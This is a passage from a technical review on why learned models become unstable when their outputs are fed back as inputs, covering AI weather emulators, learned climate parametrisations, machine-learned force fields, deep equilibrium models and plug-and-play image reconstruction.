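In GraphCast and AIFS, a model from the European weather centre ECMWF, the excess energy appeared first at the smallest scales and then spread to larger ones. SFNO and DLESyM also built up too much small-scale energy in one quantity, but the excess stayed at small scales and did little harm to the rest of the forecast.

To test how the models respond to fine-scale errors, Lehmann and colleagues added random noise to the starting maps, with the same standard deviation as the quantity being mapped, and compared each noisy rollout with a clean one. In Aurora and SFNO, the difference between the two rollouts shrank over the first days as the model removed the noise. It then grew as the rollouts developed different weather, which is expected in a chaotic system, before levelling off. In GraphCast, the difference soon grew exponentially. Aurora produced realistic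 weather within about 50 steps even when the researchers replaced all its starting weather maps with a picture of a cat.

Aurora and SFNO produced different weather from different random starting maps, and their rollouts did not closely copy particular days in the training data.

These tests suggest that a stable weather model shrinks errors that make a map look unlike real weather (a gain below 1), even though it amplifies differences between two plausible weather patterns (a gain above 1). Shrinking those errors also limits distribution shift, because each step brings the next input closer to the training data. By contrast, Park and colleagues found that their Lorenz network badly mispredicted how fast stray states return to normal.

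However, a model can remove noise and still produce a poor rollout. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise, but its forecasts settled into unrealistic maps. SFNO failed when the noise was ten times stronger. Aurora failed when the noise was in its fixed maps of land, soil and mountains, which it receives again at every step and cannot correct.

The date also strongly affects the forecast. When given January weather with a June date, Aurora and AIFS both moved to June weather within days. The date therefore acts as an outside correction, but only for the season, not for the position of a storm.

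### Which design choices matter

Lehmann and colleagues then trained small versions of Aurora and SFNO from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. Removing the *skip connections*, which carry values directly from an early part of a network to a later one, raised the error on held-out data by only about 11% in Aurora and 5% in SFNO. But the near-surface temperature lost its seasonal cycle after 8 days in Aurora and 78 days in SFNO. A developer who compared only the one-step errors might have considered the connections unimportant.

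A network can predict either the next state, called an *absolute target*, or the change from the current state, called a *residual target*. When the small Aurora predicted the change, its temperature blew up after 72 days. One possible reason is that a residual model adds its prediction to the current state, so any noise in that state remains unless the predicted change cancels it. But predicting the change made SFNO's short forecasts and seasons more accurate. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the two models may differ because SFNO has a long skip connection, which already passes the current state directly to its output. GraphCast and AIFS both predict changes, which could help explain why they blow up, but the team did not retrain them to check.

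Most other choices had little effect on stability. The small Aurora stayed stable with different attention windows, another type of normalisation, a coarser grid, or 3 atmospheric levels instead of 13. It also stayed stable when trained without maps of land and mountains. Removing the date left it stable but without seasons. Shrinking it from 113 million to 21 million parameters also removed the realistic seasonal cycle.

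The researchers also ran versions of the models saved at different points in training. None became unstable, but how accurately they simulated the seasons could change considerably from one saved version to the next and was only moderately related to their one-step error. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review, likewise warns that a lower short-range error does not guarantee a smaller climate bias.

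### Do poorly learned details cause the failures?

Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, attribute the failures to *spectral bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn large patterns well and fine ones poorly. Any map is a sum of waves of different lengths. For a simple network with one hidden layer, the training signal from each wave is roughly proportional to

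A(k)·exp(−πk/(2w))

Here k is the wavenumber (higher for finer waves), A(k) is the network's error at that wavenumber, and w is the size of a weight. With w = 1, the exponential factor is 0.21 for k = 1 but only 0.0004 for k = 5. Fine waves also carry little energy, so A(k) is small too. Training therefore barely corrects them.

The resulting errors grow because fine and large patterns interact in a turbulent flow. According to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, a model that ends up with too much energy blows up, while one with too little stays bounded but drifts into unrealistic states. They call spectral bias a universal cause but acknowledge that GraphCast's fine-scale error appeared to stay constant and that its instability might have another cause.

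In the researchers' experiments, getting the details right for one step was not enough to keep the rollouts stable. A training penalty gave a network the correct fine-scale energy after one step, but the rollout error grew faster than without the penalty. A more accurate time-stepping method slowed the growth for about 30 days. With both changes, the error still became unrealistically large by about day 60. The rollouts became stable only when the researchers also adjusted the network's last layers every two simulated days to restore the average fine-scale energy of the training data. This version ran for 300,000 days on a simplified two-layer atmosphere and for ten years on coarse weather maps, though without a seasonal cycle.

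McCabe, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stability of Autoregressive Neural Operators*, point to a more specific source of fine-scale error in networks that, like FourCastNet, repeatedly split a map into waves and recombine them. A line of 16 grid points can represent at most eight waves. If a layer squares a pattern of six waves, it creates a pattern of twelve, which looks exactly like four waves on this grid. This effect, called *aliasing*, puts energy into the wrong waves, and the energy can accumulate as the loop repeats.

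McCabe and colleagues rearranged the network so that a learned filter follows each operation that can cause aliasing, and capped the filters' gain at 1. They also corrected a geometric fault in FourCastNet, which treated the top and bottom edges of the world map as neighbours, so that its forecast at the North Pole depended on the weather at the South Pole. The original model showed signs of divergence after about 50 steps. The revised model ran for 400 steps, or 100 days, without diverging, although its temperatures became unrealistic near coasts and mountains from about step 100.

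The 2026 benchmark partly supports these accounts, since GraphCast and AIFS started to fail at fine scales and the original FourCastNet failed within days. But a model can lose fine detail and still produce a good rollout. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* that Aurora and SFNO lose more than half the energy of the finest wind patterns. Yet both kept realistic seasons for two years from all four start dates, with near-surface temperatures only about half a degree too low on average. Losing some detail may even help, because blurring a map also removes noise.

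Filtering does not fully explain SFNO's stability either. The model still did not blow up when Lehmann and colleagues enlarged its internal grid so that it could keep more of the finest waves. Some researchers had attributed its stability to discarding those waves.

Resolution can affect stability as much as design does. *Comparing and Contrasting DLWP Backbones on Navier-Stokes and Atmospheric Dynamics* (2024) retrained several designs on a much coarser grid with fewer variables and ran them for 73,000 steps, or 50 simulated years. The GraphCast and FourCastNet designs, which blow up at full resolution, stayed stable on the coarse grid. A basic Fourier neural operator, the type of network FourCastNet is based on, blew up even on the coarse grid.

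### A failure that starts with inconsistent predictions

Wang and colleagues found a different early sign of failure in FourCastNet 3, a newer model. They ran it 40 times without corrections, and every run blew up within two years. In the real atmosphere, the temperature and humidity of a layer of air determine its thickness, because warm air expands. This relationship is called *hydrostatic balance*. The model predicts temperature, humidity and height separately, so its predictions can violate this balance.

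In the 20 runs the researchers examined for early signs, this mismatch passed a fixed limit at least 58 days before the blow-up, and typically 66 days before. Average temperatures were usually still close to normal at that point. The mismatch was largest over the tropics, about 16 to 20 kilometres up.

Their correction, HADRIAN, does not change the forecast until the mismatch passes the limit. From then on, it moves upper-atmosphere heights up to a tenth of the way back towards balance before each new step. It also limits extreme tropical winds and surface temperatures. All 40 corrected runs lasted the full two years, and their storms and fine details stayed close to those in ERA5, so the correction does not work by blurring the weather. When the researchers repeated 20 runs without the height adjustment, all of them failed. Without the wind limit, 12 of the 20 failed.

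Once the model received corrected inputs, its predictions were nearly balanced before any further correction. This suggests that the model produces unbalanced predictions mainly when its input is already unbalanced, as expected under distribution shift.

Whether the correction works depends on how the model fails. In single test runs, adapted versions of it improved GraphCast, AIFS and Aurora, but FuXi departed from realistic weather sooner with the correction than without it. For Pangu-Weather, the correction would never switch on because the model's predictions remain consistent with each other even as its climate becomes wrong. Its whole atmosphere gradually cools, and the layers get thinner as they cool.

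### Bounded but wrong

Pangu-Weather stayed bounded, but its six-hour network settled into a global state that no longer changed, effectively a fixed point of the loop. This is probably because the model does not receive the date. Its only information about the season comes from its own last forecast, so if each step moves that forecast slightly towards typical weather, the season gradually fades. The small Aurora lost its seasons in the same way when it was trained without the date.

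A single map from a long rollout can still look convincing, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues averaged ten simulated years. Pangu-Weather had strong average winds high above the equator, where the real average is close to zero. FourCastNetv2, which uses the SFNO design, had unrealistic averages near the poles.

Models that maintain a seasonal cycle can still get extremes badly wrong. In SFNO's rollout of 2021–2024, the Amazon had 1,177 unusually cold days, compared with 124 in ERA5. Aurora produced 8 unusually hot days there, compared with 237 in ERA5.

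Developers build climate emulators for long simulations, usually with coarser grids, and some are stable for decades or longer. Lehmann and colleagues cite rollouts of up to 1,000 years for one emulator, ACE2. However, ACE2 receives sea-surface temperatures as external input throughout the run, so the ocean surface cannot drift along with the atmosphere.

NeuralGCM also receives sea temperatures from outside, and it combines a network with conventional equations for the large-scale flow. In *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), 22 of 37 runs from different start dates lasted the full 40 years. A developer who tried only one of those start dates would have had about a 60% chance of concluding the model was stable. A later version was much more reliable. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) reports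 that all 37 of its 20-year runs were stable, and so were 731 of its 732 runs of 22 years.

Even a stable climate emulator may respond wrongly to a warmer world. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models, including versions of ACE2 and NeuralGCM, on the years 1979–2024. Most reproduced the average climate in ERA5 better than a conventional model did, though they had the advantage of training on ERA5. Several underestimated the recent warming.

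The researchers then raised the sea-surface temperature by two and four degrees everywhere, and three of the models implausibly predicted that land would cool. One of the three, cBottle, generates each weather state from the sea temperatures and other inputs without using its previous output, so compounding error cannot explain its mistake. The unfamiliar sea temperatures are the more likely cause.

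## Learned parts inside conventional simulators

Some simulators use a learned component for only one part of the calculation. The component supplies a single term, such as the heating from clouds or the force on an atom. A conventional numerical solver combines this term with known equations and calculates the state a moment later, which becomes the component's next input. In symbols, the state x changes at the rate

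g(x) + f(x)

where g is the known physics and f is the learned term.

Two parts of a simulation can each be stable alone but unstable when coupled. Suppose a simulation has small errors in humidity and in upward wind. If the wind is correct, the humidity error shrinks by a tenth at each step, and if the humidity is correct, the wind error shrinks at the same rate. But at each step, each error also adds a fifth of its size to the other, because moist air causes heating that strengthens the updraught, and the updraught draws in more moisture. If both errors start at 1, both are 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 after one step and about 117 after 50. A test that held either quantity at its correct value would miss this *coupled instability*, because the gain around a loop depends on all its parts together.

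### Clouds and convection in climate models

The grid cells of a climate model are often 100 kilometres wide or more, far larger than a thunderstorm. A conventional scheme, a *parametrisation*, estimates the combined effect of all the storms in a cell. A network can learn this effect from a finer simulation. The network takes the temperature and humidity at each height above one cell and predicts how fast the air there warms and moistens.

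Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues studied three such networks in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection* (2020). Offline, the networks responded realistically to moist and unstable air. But one, trained on 80 days of a simulation with a four-kilometre grid, crashed its climate model after six days. The other two shared a design. One ran for several simulated years, while the other, which had harder training data and less tuning, crashed every run within 2 to 15 days.

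To diagnose the problem without running the full climate model, the researchers coupled the networks to a much simpler solver. They calculated how much a small change in temperature or humidity at one height alters each network's predicted heating and moistening at every height. They then combined these sensitivities with equations for gravity waves, in which air bobs up and down because it is heavier or lighter than its surroundings. The equations assume one horizontal direction, no rotation and no average wind. For each wavelength, the combined equations form a matrix whose eigenvalues give a wave's growth rate (real part) and speed (imaginary part).

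The networks that crashed had growing waves that travelled faster than five metres per second. Growing patterns that stayed in place did not cause crashes. In the network that failed after six days, one wave moved at 44 metres per second and grew about 3.6-fold per day. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues suspect that the amplification of such waves carries the simulation to the edge of the training data, and that the network's extrapolated heating under this distribution shift causes the final blow-up.

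The first remedy was to remove the upper-atmosphere inputs. Storms carry moisture upwards, so moist air high up goes with heavy rain in the training data, and a network can learn to predict rain from moisture that the rainstorm put there. Inside the loop, this correlation can turn into a feedback. In the wave test, removing only the upper humidity or only the upper temperature left growing waves that moved at 50 metres per second or more. With both removed, the only waves that still grew moved at about one metre per second or less. A network trained without these inputs ran stably in the climate model.

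The other unstable network still crashed after about three days without the upper inputs, so the researchers averaged its predictions over 128 randomly altered copies of each input. The wave test indicated that the growing waves would mostly disappear once the alterations reached about 16%. In the climate model, no run lasted more than 21 days with alterations of 15% or less, but much longer runs became possible at 20%.

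The wave test has limits. When the researchers calculated slopes at single inputs, even the stable network appeared to have growing waves that travelled faster than 300 metres per second, so they had to average the slopes over altered inputs too. They do not recommend this averaging as a general fix, because large alterations push the inputs outside the training data.

### Random forests and bounded predictions

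A *random forest* is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions and returns the average output of the training examples with the same answers. The forest's prediction therefore stays within the range of its training outputs even when the input is unlike the training data, whereas a neural network's prediction can fall outside that range.

*Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics* (Brenowitz, Henn and colleagues, 2020) compared a neural network and a random forest on the same data, from a global simulation with a three-kilometre grid and realistic land and mountains. The network explained more of the variation in heating at every height, although its global average was more biased. Each method then supplied the effects of clouds in a model with a 200-kilometre grid. The simulation with the network crashed after about seven days, while the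 one with the forest completed all ten days.

Ten days is short for a climate model, but earlier studies had also found forests more stable than networks. However, the forest's atmosphere gradually dried out, and until the crash the network more accurately forecast the height of the 500-millibar pressure level, a standard measure of large-scale weather. Bounded predictions prevent the learned heating from growing without limit, but they can still make the climate drift.

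### Training a network while it runs in the loop

A network could instead learn the right response to the unfamiliar states it causes. *Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases* (Rasp, 2019) proposes a second stage of training to teach this. A coarse model runs with the network alongside a high-resolution model, and a correction term continually pulls the high-resolution model towards the coarse model's state. The network learns to predict the high-resolution model's change at each step, minus the change due to this pull and the change that the coarse model's known equations already supply. The high-resolution model plays the same role as the expert in DAgger.

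A pull that is too strong can force the high-resolution model into unnatural behaviour. If it is too weak, the two models are in different states, so the correct response for one is no longer correct for the other.

Rasp tested the method on Lorenz 96, a simplified atmosphere with 36 slow variables and ten fast ones attached to each. The network predicted the effect of the fast variables on the slow ones. He first trained it on data from a system with the wrong settings, and the coupled stage then moved its predictions close to the correct relationship. As he points out, this is only a sanity check, because a network trained offline is already stable in Lorenz 96, so the test could not show that the method cures instability. Rasp also notes that the method corrects only short-term errors, so long-term biases may remain, and that a network could still fail in a climate unlike any in its training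 data.

### Hybrid climate models with real geography

Many early tests used an imaginary planet with no land. In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 90 networks on a planet with real continents, though the simulation divided the atmosphere into only 384 columns. The networks had six designs, five of them based on winning entries in a public competition. The researchers trained each design in five ways, with three random starts for each. Most of the networks ran stably for the whole test of four or five simulated years, and the researchers conclude that stability is now reproducible in this setting. All 90 networks shared a constraint, taken from earlier work, that uses temperature to divide cloud water into liquid and ice.

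Offline scores still did not predict which networks would fail. One of the five ways of training added inputs such as recent rates of heating and moistening, which improved the offline scores of all six designs. Squeezeformer, the design with the best offline scores, had run without drift on the standard inputs but crashed within ten simulated days with the extra ones. ConvNeXt drifted badly on the standard inputs, but with the extra ones it had the lowest temperature error of any design. Networks that differed only in their random start had almost the same offline scores, yet one version of a design could crash after more than three years while the others finished.

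Sarauer and colleagues had to limit the outputs of their cloud network to run it for ten years in ICON. The network occasionally predicted a loss of more water than the air contained, and the simulation crashed within days unless a rule reset negative amounts of water to zero. With this rule it ran for several years. A second rule, which kept predicted rates of change within the range of the training data, extended the run to the full ten. The rules typically affected fewer than one in a thousand grid points at each step. Forcing each grid cell to conserve water exactly was also physically sensible and kept the simulation stable, but it put clouds at the wrong heights, so the researchers left that rule out.

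The ten-year run was stable, but it showed signs of distribution shift. After the researchers tuned the rest of the model, the version with the network matched January observations as well as the conventional version did, but its mismatch in July was 0.47, compared with 0.21 for the conventional version. Sarauer and colleagues suspect that the network had overfitted to January, the only month in its training data.

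A hybrid model can also rely more on the conventional scheme when the network is unreliable. In *Beyond the Training Data* (2025), a network trained on data from one climate model runs in another, ICON-A. The network predicts both the effect of storms and its own error, and the hybrid gives more weight to the conventional scheme when the predicted error is high. Several versions of the hybrid outperformed the conventional scheme alone, for example in rainfall statistics.

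The rest of the simulator may also need to change. Developers adjust conventional schemes to work together, so the errors of one may offset those of another. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* reports that, in a different version of ICON-A, the advantages of a learned scheme appeared only after developers recalibrated it together with the existing schemes.

### Forces between atoms

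In molecular dynamics, the learned component predicts the force on every atom. A numerical integrator then applies Newton's laws to move the atoms, usually in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), and the new positions go back to the component. Quantum-mechanical calculations supply the training data but are too slow to use at every step of a long simulation. Most of these networks predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and derive the forces from its slope. The energy as a function of all the atoms' positions is called the *potential energy surface*.

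In *Forces are not Enough*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared nine networks on force error and performance in simulation. For small molecules, they counted a run as stable until any bond was at least half an ångström longer or shorter than normal, which is almost half the length of a typical carbon–hydrogen bond. For water, they checked the distances between atoms throughout the liquid. The table gives average results for six of the networks, with force errors in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström and stable times in picoseconds (thousands of femtoseconds). The longest possible stable time was 300 picoseconds for naphthalene, a small organic molecule, and 500 for water.

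| Network | Naphthalene: force error | Naphthalene: stable time | Water: force error | Water: stable time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPot-SE | 13.4 | 246 | 5.8 | 247 |
| ForceNet | 9.9 | 300 | 10.9 | 7 |
| PaiNN | 3.8 | 300 | 5.1 | 12 |
| SphereNet | 1.5 | 6 | 16.1 | 500 |
| GemNet-T | 1.5 | 8 | 0.7 | 25 |
| NequIP | 1.1 | 300 | 1.5 | 500 |

GemNet-T had the lowest force error on water, but its simulations collapsed after 25 picoseconds on average. SphereNet had the highest force error and finished every run, but it modeled water poorly because its error in how fast the molecules spread out was almost as large as the true value. NequIP was both stable and accurate, so the two aims do not conflict. In a solid battery material, where atoms move more slowly, most of the networks finished their runs, and lower force errors did go with better estimates of how fast lithium moves.

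The collapses usually began with a local error, such as one badly stretched bond, which then spread very quickly. Shorter time steps did not make GemNet-T more stable on water, which suggests that the integrator did not cause the collapses. Increasing the training data from 10,000 to 90,000 water structures helped DeepPot-SE but did not stabilise GemNet-T. All these structures came from a single simulation at room temperature, so even the larger sample contained few badly distorted molecules.

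The way a network calculates forces can also affect whether a simulation stays stable. GemNet-dT predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy, so its forces need not conserve energy. On alanine dipeptide, a small protein-like molecule, its force error was slightly lower than GemNet-T's, but it completed none of its six simulations, while GemNet-T completed all six. Both networks were stable on the battery material.

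### Holes in the energy surface

A *hole* is a region where a network predicts a low energy for arrangements whose true energy is very high. *Teachers that teach the irrelevant* (Yuan and Head-Gordon, 2025) traces holes to the training data, which consist mostly of low-energy arrangements. The true energy rises steeply when two atoms almost overlap or a bond is nearly torn apart. Without examples of this, the network tends to predict a typical low energy instead.

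A simulation is likely to find such a hole even if the offline test does not. At a fixed temperature, it visits an arrangement with a probability proportional to exp(−U/kT), where U is the energy, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 500 kelvin, an arrangement one electronvolt above the normal energy is less than a ten-billionth as likely as a normal one. If the network predicts that the arrangement is only a tenth of an electronvolt above normal, it becomes about a tenth as likely as a normal one. An offline test on realistic structures would almost never include this arrangement, so the mistake would barely affect the measured force error.

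In simulations of aspirin, two hydrogen atoms moved too close together, collided and flew apart. In other runs, a hydrogen atom drifted away from its carbon atom because the network predicted almost no force to pull it back. In simulations of water, the network failed at bond angles above 150 degrees, far from the normal angle of about 105. A molecule that reached this range became nearly straight, took up more room and collided with a neighbour.

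### Training for stability

Developers often fix an unstable learned force field by *active learning*, in which they run the simulation, make new quantum calculations for the structures where it fails, and retrain the network. Raja, Amin and colleagues (2024), in *Stability-Aware Training of Machine Learning Force Fields with Differentiable Boltzmann Estimators*, avoid the new calculations. Their method first trains a network on forces and energies as usual, then runs many simulations in parallel until a set fraction become unstable. It rewinds these to just before the failure and adjusts the network until the simulations match a known average property of the real system, such as the distribution of distances between atoms. It then repeats the cycle, and it keeps training on the original forces because very different energy surfaces can produce the same average property.

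To adjust the network, the method needs to know how each weight affects the average property. Calculating this back through thousands of simulation steps would take too much memory and could itself become unstable. Raja and colleagues use the probability formula above instead. If g is the property, θ is a weight and angle brackets denote an average over the simulated arrangements, then

d⟨g⟩/dθ = (⟨g⟩·⟨dU/dθ⟩ − ⟨g·dU/dθ⟩)/(kT)

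For example, if increasing a weight raises the predicted energy of overstretched molecules more than that of normal ones, overstretched molecules become rarer. The formula needs only a sample of arrangements, not the path between them.

For aspirin, the method increased the median stable time of a SchNet network from 42 to 602 picoseconds. The network was originally trained on 1,000 structures, yet it became more stable than ordinary networks trained on 50,000. For water, a GemNet-T network completed all five one-nanosecond runs, up from one. Its estimate of how fast water molecules spread out rose from 1.3 to 2.4, close to the reference value of 2.3. The force and energy errors rose slightly, so the less stable networks would have scored better on an offline test.

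Yuan and Head-Gordon instead changed how training starts. They moved the atoms of each molecule at random, producing distortions as severe as those at 45,000 kelvin, and calculated the energies with a classical force field, a simple formula that is quick to compute. The formula is inaccurate, but it correctly gives a high energy to overlapping atoms and broken bonds. The network trained on these examples first. Training it next on a smaller set of quantum calculations made it accurate for realistic structures. Like the noise in robot demonstrations, the extreme examples cover states that ordinary recordings leave out.

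Yuan and Head-Gordon found that simulations of aspirin often lost atoms within tens of picoseconds when the networks skipped this first stage, but stayed stable when the networks were pre-trained. Pre-training also lowered the test error, but that did not explain the improvement, because ordinary networks with more data and lower errors were hardly more stable. For water, pre-training on single molecules was enough to keep the liquid stable for the full 100-picosecond test. The method also worked for burning hydrogen, where bonds have to break. An earlier team's simulations of that problem still failed occasionally after 50 rounds of active learning with 46,182 extra quantum calculations.

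### General-purpose interatomic potentials

Developers now also train large *universal potentials*, which predict energies and forces for many kinds of molecules and materials. Their stability varies widely. In *UniFFBench* (2025), the models ORB and MatterSim completed every 50-picosecond simulation, while CHGNet and M3GNet failed in more than 85% of theirs. Errors in energy and force at the start of a run correlated poorly with its later stability.

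Training data seems to explain more of this variation than network design. *MOFSimBench* (2025) tested universal potentials on 100 metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals, and found that stability depended most on the training data, especially on whether the data included structures far from equilibrium. All the models still gave some badly wrong results, which may indicate remaining holes.

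Benchmarks have also begun to test stability directly. *MLIPAudit* (2025) simulates large biological molecules for 100,000 steps and checks for sudden jumps in temperature and for hydrogen atoms that drift away. Another benchmark, MLIP Arena, simulates random mixtures of materials under increasingly extreme conditions. Its original pressure test went up to 500 gigapascals. *MP-ALOE* (2025) reduced the maximum to 100 gigapascals to stay closer to physically attainable pressures.

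The universal potential in *ILMlip* (2026) completed 119 of 120 runs in MLIP Arena's heating test. It failed most clearly on molten alkali chlorides, such as liquid table salt, where its predicted densities were 11% to 18% too low. Part of this error came from the quantum calculations in its training data, which leave out a weak attraction between atoms.

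## Iterating a network to a fixed point

A fixed-point iteration works on one problem by repeatedly applying a map to its own output until the result stops changing. It can fail to converge or converge to a wrong value.

### What a contraction guarantees

Under the contraction theorem, which Stefan Banach published in 1922, any map whose worst-case gain L is below 1 has exactly one fixed point, and repeated passes approach it from every starting value. After k passes, the distance to the fixed point is at most L^k times the original distance. Reducing the distance a hundredfold takes 7 passes if L is 0.5, 44 if L is 0.9, and 459 if L is 0.99.

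The theorem can also be used to decide when to stop iterating. If a pass changes the value by c, the value before that pass was at most c/(1 − L) from the fixed point. With L = 0.99, a change of 0.001 means that value could have been as far as 0.1 from the fixed point.

A learned map f usually has a different fixed point from the true map F. Call the true fixed point x and the learned one y, so that x = F(x) and y = f(y). If f has gain L and makes an error of at most ε at x, then

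|y − x| ≤ |f(y) − f(x)| + |f(x) − F(x)| ≤ L·|y − x| + ε

and therefore

|y − x| ≤ ε/(1 − L)

Errors in a contracting rollout also stop growing at this same level. In a fixed-point iteration, though, ε is the learned map's error at the correct answer only. The map's errors elsewhere do not loosen the bound, as long as the gain stays below 1.

Suppose the true map is 0.5x + 5, which settles at 10, and the learned map is 0.95x + 0.6. At x = 10 the learned map returns 10.1, an error of 0.1. But when iterated, it settles at its fixed point of 12, so the final error is 2, twenty times the one-step error. The table compares this map with two that never settle.

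| Map | Fixed point | Slope there | First values | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x − 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 | Moves away without limit |
| 3.2x(1 − x) | 0.6875 | −1.2 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.512, 0.7995 | Alternates between about 0.513 and 0.799 |
| 0.95x + 0.6 | 12 | 0.95 | 10, 10.1, 10.195, 10.285 | Settles at 12 instead of 10 |

### Damping

*Damping* replaces each new value with a weighted average of the old and new ones:

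next x = η·f(x) + (1 − η)·x

where η is between 0 and 1. With η = 0.5, the oscillating map 3.2x(1 − x) gives 0.5, 0.65, 0.689 and 0.6873, and soon settles at 0.6875. Without damping, each pass overshoots the fixed point and lands further away on the other side. Averaging cancels most of the overshoot, because it changes the slope at the fixed point from −1.2 to 0.5 × (−1.2) + 0.5 = −0.1.

Damping cannot make the iteration of 2x − 1 converge, because the damped map's slope is 1 + η, which is still above 1. Newton's method, which uses the slope to estimate where output equals input, finds the map's fixed point in one step. Damping also cannot correct a wrong answer, because it does not move fixed points. With damping, 0.95x + 0.6 still converges to 12, but more slowly.

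*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for a state with many components. Near a fixed point, the iteration converges for a small enough η if every eigenvalue of the map's Jacobian has a real part below 1.

### Deep equilibrium models

An ordinary deep network passes its input through a stack of different layers. A *deep equilibrium model* has one layer or small block f, and its output for an input x is the value z that satisfies

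z = f(z; x)

If f(z; x) = 0.5z + x, for example, the fixed point is z = 2x, and the model outputs that value. The model can use any solver to find z. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (Bai, Koltun and Kolter, 2021) explains that training needs only the fixed point and the derivatives of f there. Training memory therefore does not grow with the number of passes used to find the fixed point.

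Finding the fixed point tends to take more passes as training proceeds. By the end, a model can need more than three times as many as it did early on, even if its design guarantees convergence. Bai and colleagues suggest that training favours models that behave like deeper networks. In the one-number example, replacing the slope of 0.5 with s makes the output x/(1 − s). A slope of 0.99 therefore lets the model turn a small input into an output a hundred times larger, but each pass removes only 1% of the remaining distance to the fixed point.

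Developers usually limit the number of passes. If the solver reaches the limit before it converges, the training updates are based on a value that is not a fixed point and become unreliable. Small design changes can make this worse. When Bai and colleagues left out the normalisation at the end of the layer in a language model, the model diverged after about 25,000 training steps. Without a separate normalisation of the weights, the solver failed after about 18,000 steps.

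Their remedy is a *Jacobian penalty*, the sum of the squares of the entries in the Jacobian (the matrix of slopes) at the fixed point. The square root of this sum is never smaller than the spectral radius, so a low penalty keeps the spectral radius low. Training estimates the sum from a few random vectors, without calculating the whole matrix. The penalised models ran two to three times faster than earlier equilibrium models, and one needed fewer than six passes to classify small images. A standard penalty on large weights often made the instability worse.

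The choice of penalty matters because positive and negative slopes can cancel in a sum. An earlier method penalised the column totals of the Jacobian. Under that method, the matrix with rows (2, −2) and (−2, 2) receives no penalty because its columns each sum to zero. But it turns an error of (1, −1) into (4, −4).

A penalty at the fixed point does not directly control the passes before it. *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* (2021) describes a problem that could take more than 80 passes to solve. The paper's method applied the penalty at a randomly chosen pass to keep the whole calculation stable.

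Monotone equilibrium models restrict the layer itself. In one dimension, they keep the slope of f below 1 by a fixed margin everywhere, though the slope may be strongly negative. The difference z − f(z) then always rises with z, so it equals zero at exactly one point. Plain iteration may still overshoot, but a solver that takes suitable partial steps will converge. Unlike the penalty, monotone models guarantee a unique fixed point. Bai and colleagues object that they allow only particular kinds of layer and are hard to use at large scale.

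### Image denoisers in plug-and-play reconstruction

Cameras and medical scanners often record blurred, noisy or incomplete data. *Plug-and-play* methods reconstruct the image by alternating between adjusting it to agree better with the measurements and running a denoiser on it. At a fixed point, the effects of these two steps balance, so repeating them no longer changes the image.

In the classical version, the denoising step minimises an explicit measure of how noisy the image is. The whole loop then minimises a known quantity, which makes it possible to prove that the loop converges. A neural denoiser generally does not minimise such a measure, so the proof no longer applies.

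Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge with Properly Trained Denoisers*, proved convergence with a condition on the noise that the denoiser removes. For any two images, the removed noise may differ by at most d times the difference between the images. This allows the denoiser to amplify differences, with a gain of up to 1 + d. The measurement step has to compensate by shrinking them. In the simplest plug-and-play method, the gain of one full pass is at most

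(1 + d)·max(|1 − αm|, |1 − αM|)

Here α is the step size, and m and M describe how strongly the measurements constrain the image in the least and most constrained directions. Some step size makes this gain less than 1 if

d < 2m/(M − m)

If m = 0.1 and M = 1, the measurement step has a gain of about 0.82 at the best step size, so d must be below about 0.22. A denoiser with d = 0.2 gives a total gain of at most about 0.98, so the loop converges, though possibly slowly.

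The theorem does not apply if the measurements leave part of the image completely undetermined, because m is then zero and the measurement step does not shrink errors in that part. This excludes important uses such as super-resolution, which adds detail that the camera did not record. Ryu and colleagues also analysed a more elaborate method called plug-and-play ADMM, which has the same fixed points. It converges for any d below 1 if the step size is large enough, but it too requires m above zero.

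To meet the condition, Ryu and colleagues trained networks to predict the noise and limited the gain of every layer. A common method for limiting each layer to a gain of 1 underestimates the gain of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image. In a four-layer network trained with this method, the actual gains were 3.01, 2.96, 2.82 and 1.31. Their product, about 33, is an upper bound on the gain of the whole network, so the method gave no useful guarantee. Ryu and colleagues replaced it with one that measures the gain of the convolution itself.

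Calculating a network's exact worst-case gain is much harder than bounding it. *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge Even with Improperly Trained Denoisers* (2026) points out that the problem is NP-hard even for two layers, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. The paper therefore looks for a guarantee based on the method's design rather than the denoiser's training.

*Nonasymptotic Convergence Rates for Plug-and-Play Methods With MMSE Denoisers* (2025) notes that many of the most effective denoisers used in plug-and-play methods violate the usual conditions for guaranteed convergence and still give excellent results in practice. These conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

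### Learned density functionals

Density functional theory calculates the properties of a molecule or material from the density of its electrons. This density and the potential in which the electrons move depend on each other. A program therefore guesses a density, calculates the potential, works out the density that the potential would produce, and repeats until the two densities agree. Programs routinely damp this *self-consistent* calculation by mixing the old and new densities, because charge can otherwise slosh back and forth between parts of the system.

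The exchange–correlation part of the energy has no known exact formula that is practical to use. A neural network can supply it as a learned *density functional*, a rule that assigns an energy to each density. But the loop uses the potential, which is the slope of the energy with respect to the density, and the loop's gain depends on how fast that slope changes.

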